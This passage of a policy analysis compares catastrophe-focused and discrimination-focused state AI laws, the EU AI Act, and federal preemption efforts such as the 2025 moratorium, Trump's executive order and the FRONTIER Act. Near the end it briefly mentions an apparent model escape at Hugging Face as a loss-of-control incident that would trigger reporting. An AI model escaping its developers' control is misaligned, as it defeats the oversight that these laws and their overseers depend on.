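The EU AI Act provides less support for adding discrimination to the definition of catastrophic risk. Its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, but the practical duties on hiring are in a different part of the Act, which covers different companies and which mostly different regulators enforce. This looks much like Scott Wiener's idea of one bill for each problem, except that EU legislators passed the rules together.

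Supporters of narrow laws can answer that the broad part of the Act is the part that has had problems. Legislators have postponed its hiring rules by 16 months and could postpone them again. Colorado's 2024 act had similar problems. A law on hiring, credit, policing and schools needs standards for each area and regulators who understand them, while a law on a few large companies needs less of both.

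The postponement of the EU AI Act's rules on uses shows that everyday harms are hard to regulate in detail, but not that covering them delays protection against catastrophe. Enforcement of the Act's rules on AI models began on the planned date, even while legislators were postponing the rules on uses. If covering both kinds of harm had delayed the whole Act, the rules on models should have been late too.

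Passing the two together may have helped protect the hiring rules, because they are now law in Europe and legislators would have to vote again to remove them. Comparable bills in California never became law. But Colorado's experience shows that a postponed rule can end up much weaker.

### How far the comparison holds

Some of Europe's delays came from institutions that American states don't have. California wouldn't need 27 governments to appoint regulators, and it could write a simple test into a law without waiting for European standards bodies. New York City wrote such a test into its bias audit law, but there is little sign that most employers comply, so avoiding Europe's problems doesn't guarantee that a law will work.

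Enforcement also differs. The Act relies mainly on regulators, who can demand evidence before anyone sues, while the United States relies more on private lawsuits such as Derek Mobley's. An American law could therefore help victims considerably just by giving them information to use in court, even if it created no large regulator. The same information might help less in a country where class actions are rare.

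European politics also made a broad law easier to pass. EU legislators negotiated rules for AI uses and for models as one package, while Wiener had to win votes for a single bill and then the governor's signature. A package that passed in the EU might fail in California because it united more opponents. But Europe was not willing to regulate more in every respect. Experts told CSIS that SB 1047's duties on frontier developers would have seemed too burdensome even to strong European supporters of AI safety.

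Many of the same people helped choose the catastrophic dangers covered by SB 53 and the Code, so the overlap between the two lists is weak evidence that these are the right dangers for a model law to cover. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led one of the groups that drafted the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, also helped lead work on the Code's transparency chapter. CSIS says the two sets of rules developed together, with many of the same companies and advocacy groups taking part.

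## Whether narrow laws survive federal preemption

Supporters of catastrophe-only laws also argue that a narrow law about pandemics and runaway models draws less opposition than one about hiring, and so is more likely to pass and stay in force. A bill can fail in its own state, as SB 1047 did, or Congress can override it after it passes. Such an override is called preemption, and it follows from the constitutional rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law.

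As of early December 2026, Congress has not preempted either the narrow or the broader state AI laws, so most of the evidence is about which laws states kept and which ones people in Washington tried to remove.

### The case for one national standard

A developer that trains one model and sells it everywhere can't easily train a separate version for Illinois, so the strictest state's rules on training and testing tend to apply to the whole country, including to people who can't vote in that state.

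Differences between state rules also burden companies. If a company lost control of a model and someone was hurt, it would have to report to four offices in three states, under different deadlines. A careful company can meet all of these by following the strictest, but complying with fifty versions would be harder, especially during an emergency. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, made this argument against a "fifty-state patchwork" in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

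Federal agencies also have more of the relevant expertise. Judging whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge, which a state emergency office doesn't have. Federal agencies also know more about the foreign governments that might steal a model's weights.

The arguments for a national standard are good, and they apply best to the harms that the frontier laws cover. Finding bias in a hiring tool doesn't require a security clearance, and states have enforced their own civil rights laws for decades. If Congress applied these arguments consistently, it would displace the catastrophe laws first, contrary to the argument that their narrowness would help them survive preemption.

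The usual reply is that a federal law could set a minimum and let states go further. Newsom asked for something close to this when he signed SB 53.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models or automated decisions. The bill offered no federal safety rules in return. The ban would have applied whatever the type of harm, so it would have blocked both Colorado's discrimination act and New York's RAISE Act.

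In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. A late compromise would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws protecting children and performers, but it collapsed. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the final push against it, was worried about harm to children and musicians. Concern about such everyday harms probably did more to preserve the states' powers than concern about pandemics.

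House leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill later that year and failed. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal a state law by himself, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

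Trump singled out only one state law in the order, Colorado's. He objected that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. A draft that leaked in November had also attacked SB 53 as a burdensome disclosure law based on speculation about catastrophe, but the final version left that passage out.

This is probably the best evidence for the survival argument, but it is limited. The order still required the Commerce Department to look for laws that make companies disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment, and SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, data centers and governments' own use of AI, but he did not ask them to spare laws on catastrophic risk.

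### Lawsuits against state AI laws

xAI, the developer of Grok, has brought the main company lawsuits. It sued California over AB 2013, a law that makes developers post summaries of their training data, and argued that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over the 2024 discrimination act, and the Justice Department joined on its side. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it penalized unintended disparities while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity.

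Colorado's legislators replaced the act a few weeks later. They had already postponed it and had been discussing changes for two years, so the lawsuit may have hastened the repeal without being its main cause. In late October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* still described a court fight over Colorado.

Nobody appears to have brought a similar case against SB 53. The harm threshold may be one reason. Others may be that the act lets companies redact trade secrets and that several of the companies it covers already published much of what it requires. The lawsuit over AB 2013 suggests that a light duty unrelated to discrimination can still be challenged in court.

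The task force's other main argument, that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, is hard to win with. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farms were in other states. That precedent would help a state defend either a narrow or a broad AI law.

### Campaign money and Alex Bores

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network wanted a single national framework instead of what it saw as a patchwork of state laws. Meta started its own committees for state races.

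Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. His law dealt with mass death and billion-dollar damage, not hiring or loans, but this narrow scope did not protect him. The network's advertisements focused on his earlier job at Palantir and that company's work for immigration authorities, which suggests its strategists did not expect an attack on AI safety rules to win votes.

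Candidates who favor regulation have funding too. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, set up a rival network called Public First, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its political arm in February 2026. The industry's largest political fund spent its first money against the author of a narrow law. That choice is better evidence about the politics of AI law than the result of one crowded primary would be, because voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates.

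### How New York's act lost its ban

New York governors often use the threat of a veto to make legislative leaders promise to amend a bill after it is signed. Hochul did this with the RAISE Act, first proposing to replace most of it with the wording of SB 53. Bores and his Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained the new office in the Department of Financial Services. They lost the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and the maximum fines fell by 90 percent.

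Hochul signed the act on December 19, despite the threat in Trump's order eight days earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the act while asking for a federal law.

The bargaining over the RAISE Act fits poorly with the argument that a narrow definition of harm helps a law survive. The original bill was already limited to catastrophe, with a casualty threshold twice as high as the final one. If a narrow definition were enough to protect a bill, Hochul would have had little reason to cut it. She mainly cut companies' obligations, and she accepted a lower casualty threshold at the same time.

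### What the federal bills would displace

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Its definition of catastrophic risk used California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

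Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also have preempted California's AB 2013.

The draft met wide opposition. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum for state laws into a maximum.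 His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it.

Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). It closely copies the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, including the single-incident test, but makes one important change. It adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons, so the definition can cover a model that helps a human hacker, a case SB 53 leaves out.

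The bill's preemption clause covers only what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, who audits them on it, and what incidents they report. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. States could still regulate employers, banks and other users of AI through civil rights and consumer law, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies.

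| Federal text | Harm it defines | State laws it would displace | State laws it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | None | Most regulation of AI models and automated decisions, for ten years | Mainly general laws that treat AI like other technology |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | 50 people or $1 billion | Laws specifically on developing models, for three years | Laws on use and deployment |
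| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | General laws, rules for users, protection of minors, state procurement |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Catastrophic risks; no published definition | State AI laws; no published details | Not published |

The FRONTIER Act would preempt the three catastrophe laws but not Illinois's hiring law. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they aren't among the subjects the Act lists for preemption.

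The clause's wording leaves some doubt about whether it blocks even the laws it targets. It stops states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state could argue that a law already in force isn't new. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, and a judge might give it some weight.

Suppose California passed a law requiring frontier developers to test their models for hiring bias and publish the results. The June draft would probably have preempted it, because such a law regulates development. The FRONTIER Act would probably let it stand, since hiring bias isn't a catastrophic risk. But a developer could still argue that the Act preempts it, because the clause protecting state rules for users covers only rules that impose no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release", and a bias test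 is an evaluation.

Incident reports are more exposed to preemption because the preempted subjects include reports to a state of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which isn't limited to catastrophes. If a state required developers to report suicides linked to a chatbot, it could rely on the exception for minors when the victims were teenagers, but it might lose the power to require reports about adults.

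### A stricter copy

Federal preemption would not necessarily weaken protections, because the FRONTIER Act is stricter in several ways than any of the state laws it would replace. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so an escape like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify. The largest developers would need a licensed outside body to assess whether their precautions were adequate, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking the disclosure or assessment rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation, and defying a suspension order could cost up to $10 million a day. A disclosure violation that lasted a year could therefore cost $365 million, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

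Some people who had fought for the state laws liked the FRONTIER Act. In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. According to Capitol Releases, Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

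AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wanted Congress to keep the state laws in force until their replacements were ready. Developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but the preemption clause has no delay of its own, so for some months developers might be subject to neither set of rules.

A federal copy also depends on who runs it. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and could raise the thresholds for coverage, but not lower them. State attorneys general could not issue the emergency orders, but they could sue to enforce the disclosure duties, which gives some protection if the federal government loses interest.

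*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a still stricter proposal. It would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrode all of them, state AI laws on discrimination would be replaced by a federal law that does nothing about discrimination.

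### Catastrophe laws and discrimination laws compared

| Law | Main harm | Duties on companies | Fate in the state | Federal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Heavy | Vetoed, 2024 | None needed |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Light | In force | Criticized in the leaked order; FRONTIER Act would displace most of it |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Heavy, then light | Signed after cuts; starts January 2027 | FRONTIER Act would displace |
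| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophe | Light, plus audits | Signed; starts January 2027 | FRONTIER Act would displace |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination | Heavy | Postponed, then replaced before it started | Named in the order; Justice Department joined a lawsuit |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions | Light | Signed; starts January 2027 | FRONTIER Act would leave the rules for users |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Discrimination | Heavy | Vetoed, 2025 | None needed |
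| California AB 2930 and AB 1018 | Discrimination | Heavy | Failed or stalled | None needed |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination | Ban and notice | In force | FRONTIER Act would leave it |
| Texas HB 149 | Several, including intentional discrimination | Light | In force | FRONTIER Act would leave the rules for users |

Three of the four catastrophe bills became law, while the ambitious discrimination bills all failed or never took effect. By that measure, the argument that narrow laws survive looks right.

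The column on duties fits the results better. Every bill with heavy duties died, lost them, or was replaced by a lighter one, whichever harm it addressed. The bills with lighter duties survived, including several about discrimination. "Heavy" is a judgment, and it is easy to define it to fit a known outcome. Illinois's audit requirement, for example, is a real burden, yet it passed. But the same pattern appears within each state. In California and New York, the bills still addressed catastrophic harm but their duties shrank, and a governor who had objected then signed. In Colorado, the subject remained automated decisions, and the new act passed once legislators had removed the duty to prevent discrimination.

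Companion chatbot laws are the worst fit for the argument that a catastrophe-only threshold helps a law survive preemption, since they have no casualty threshold and states have kept passing them. Trump's request for a preemption bill exempted child safety, and so does the FRONTIER Act. That popular cause, which concerns everyday harm, has had better protection in Washington than catastrophe prevention has.

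### Why the discrimination laws did worse

The number of businesses covered explains much of the difference in opposition to SB 53 and Colorado's 2024 act. SB 53 covers perhaps eight companies, while Colorado's act would have covered employers, banks, landlords, insurers and hospitals across the state, including some in every legislator's district. A frontier law that also required its eight developers to test for bias would not necessarily attract the same opposition as Colorado's act.

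Company support is harder to separate from the other causes. The leading developers' acceptance of SB 53 must have made Newsom's decision easier, but they had reasons to accept it unrelated to the 50-person threshold. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though it also focused on catastrophe, so companies seem to have responded to the burdens a bill would place on them.

Partisan conflict over disparate impact explains what happened in Washington well. In April 2025, months before his order on AI, Trump had told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Colorado's act was a convenient target for him because its definition of discrimination included unequal effects. Texas's Republican legislature accepted a discrimination rule that required proof of intent.

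Hostility to civil rights law does less to explain what happened in the states. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in Colorado when the state gave up its 2024 act, and they controlled California's legislature when AB 2930 and AB 1018 failed. Those legislators were hearing from businesses about assessments, paperwork and liability, and they were not hostile to civil rights law.

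A catastrophe-only harm threshold probably makes a state law slightly more likely to survive federal preemption. It kept SB 53 out of the dispute over disparate impact and made the law easy to describe as a public safety law. But the threshold did not save SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act. It also gave the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act a clearly defined set of state duties to take over.

No state has tried a bill that requires only large frontier developers to publish the results of bias tests. Such a bill would test the argument for narrow laws because it would have light duties and few companies to object, but would raise the issue that Trump attacked in Colorado's law. If it passed and lasted, the catastrophe-only threshold would look much less important, but if it failed where SB 53 succeeded, supporters of narrow laws would have the evidence they now lack.

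### After the midterms

The Hugging Face attack increased interest in Congress but did not produce a law. On September 16, Rep. Lori Trahan and nine other House members from both parties urged House leaders to act on such "warning shots", according to her office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee that month, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow.

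Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3 will expire with the current Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of the next one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Any federal law will need some Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. That remains true even though Democrats might insist on keeping state discrimination laws or adding protections against everyday harms. Catastrophic risk is the subject on which members of both parties have already written bills together, so it is the most likely subject of a federal law. State laws on catastrophic risk are therefore the most likely to be preempted.

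States will have at least a short time to use their laws before the new Congress could preempt them. The New York and Illinois frontier laws are due to take effect on January 1, two days before that Congress begins. Colorado's replacement act is due to take effect the same day, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.
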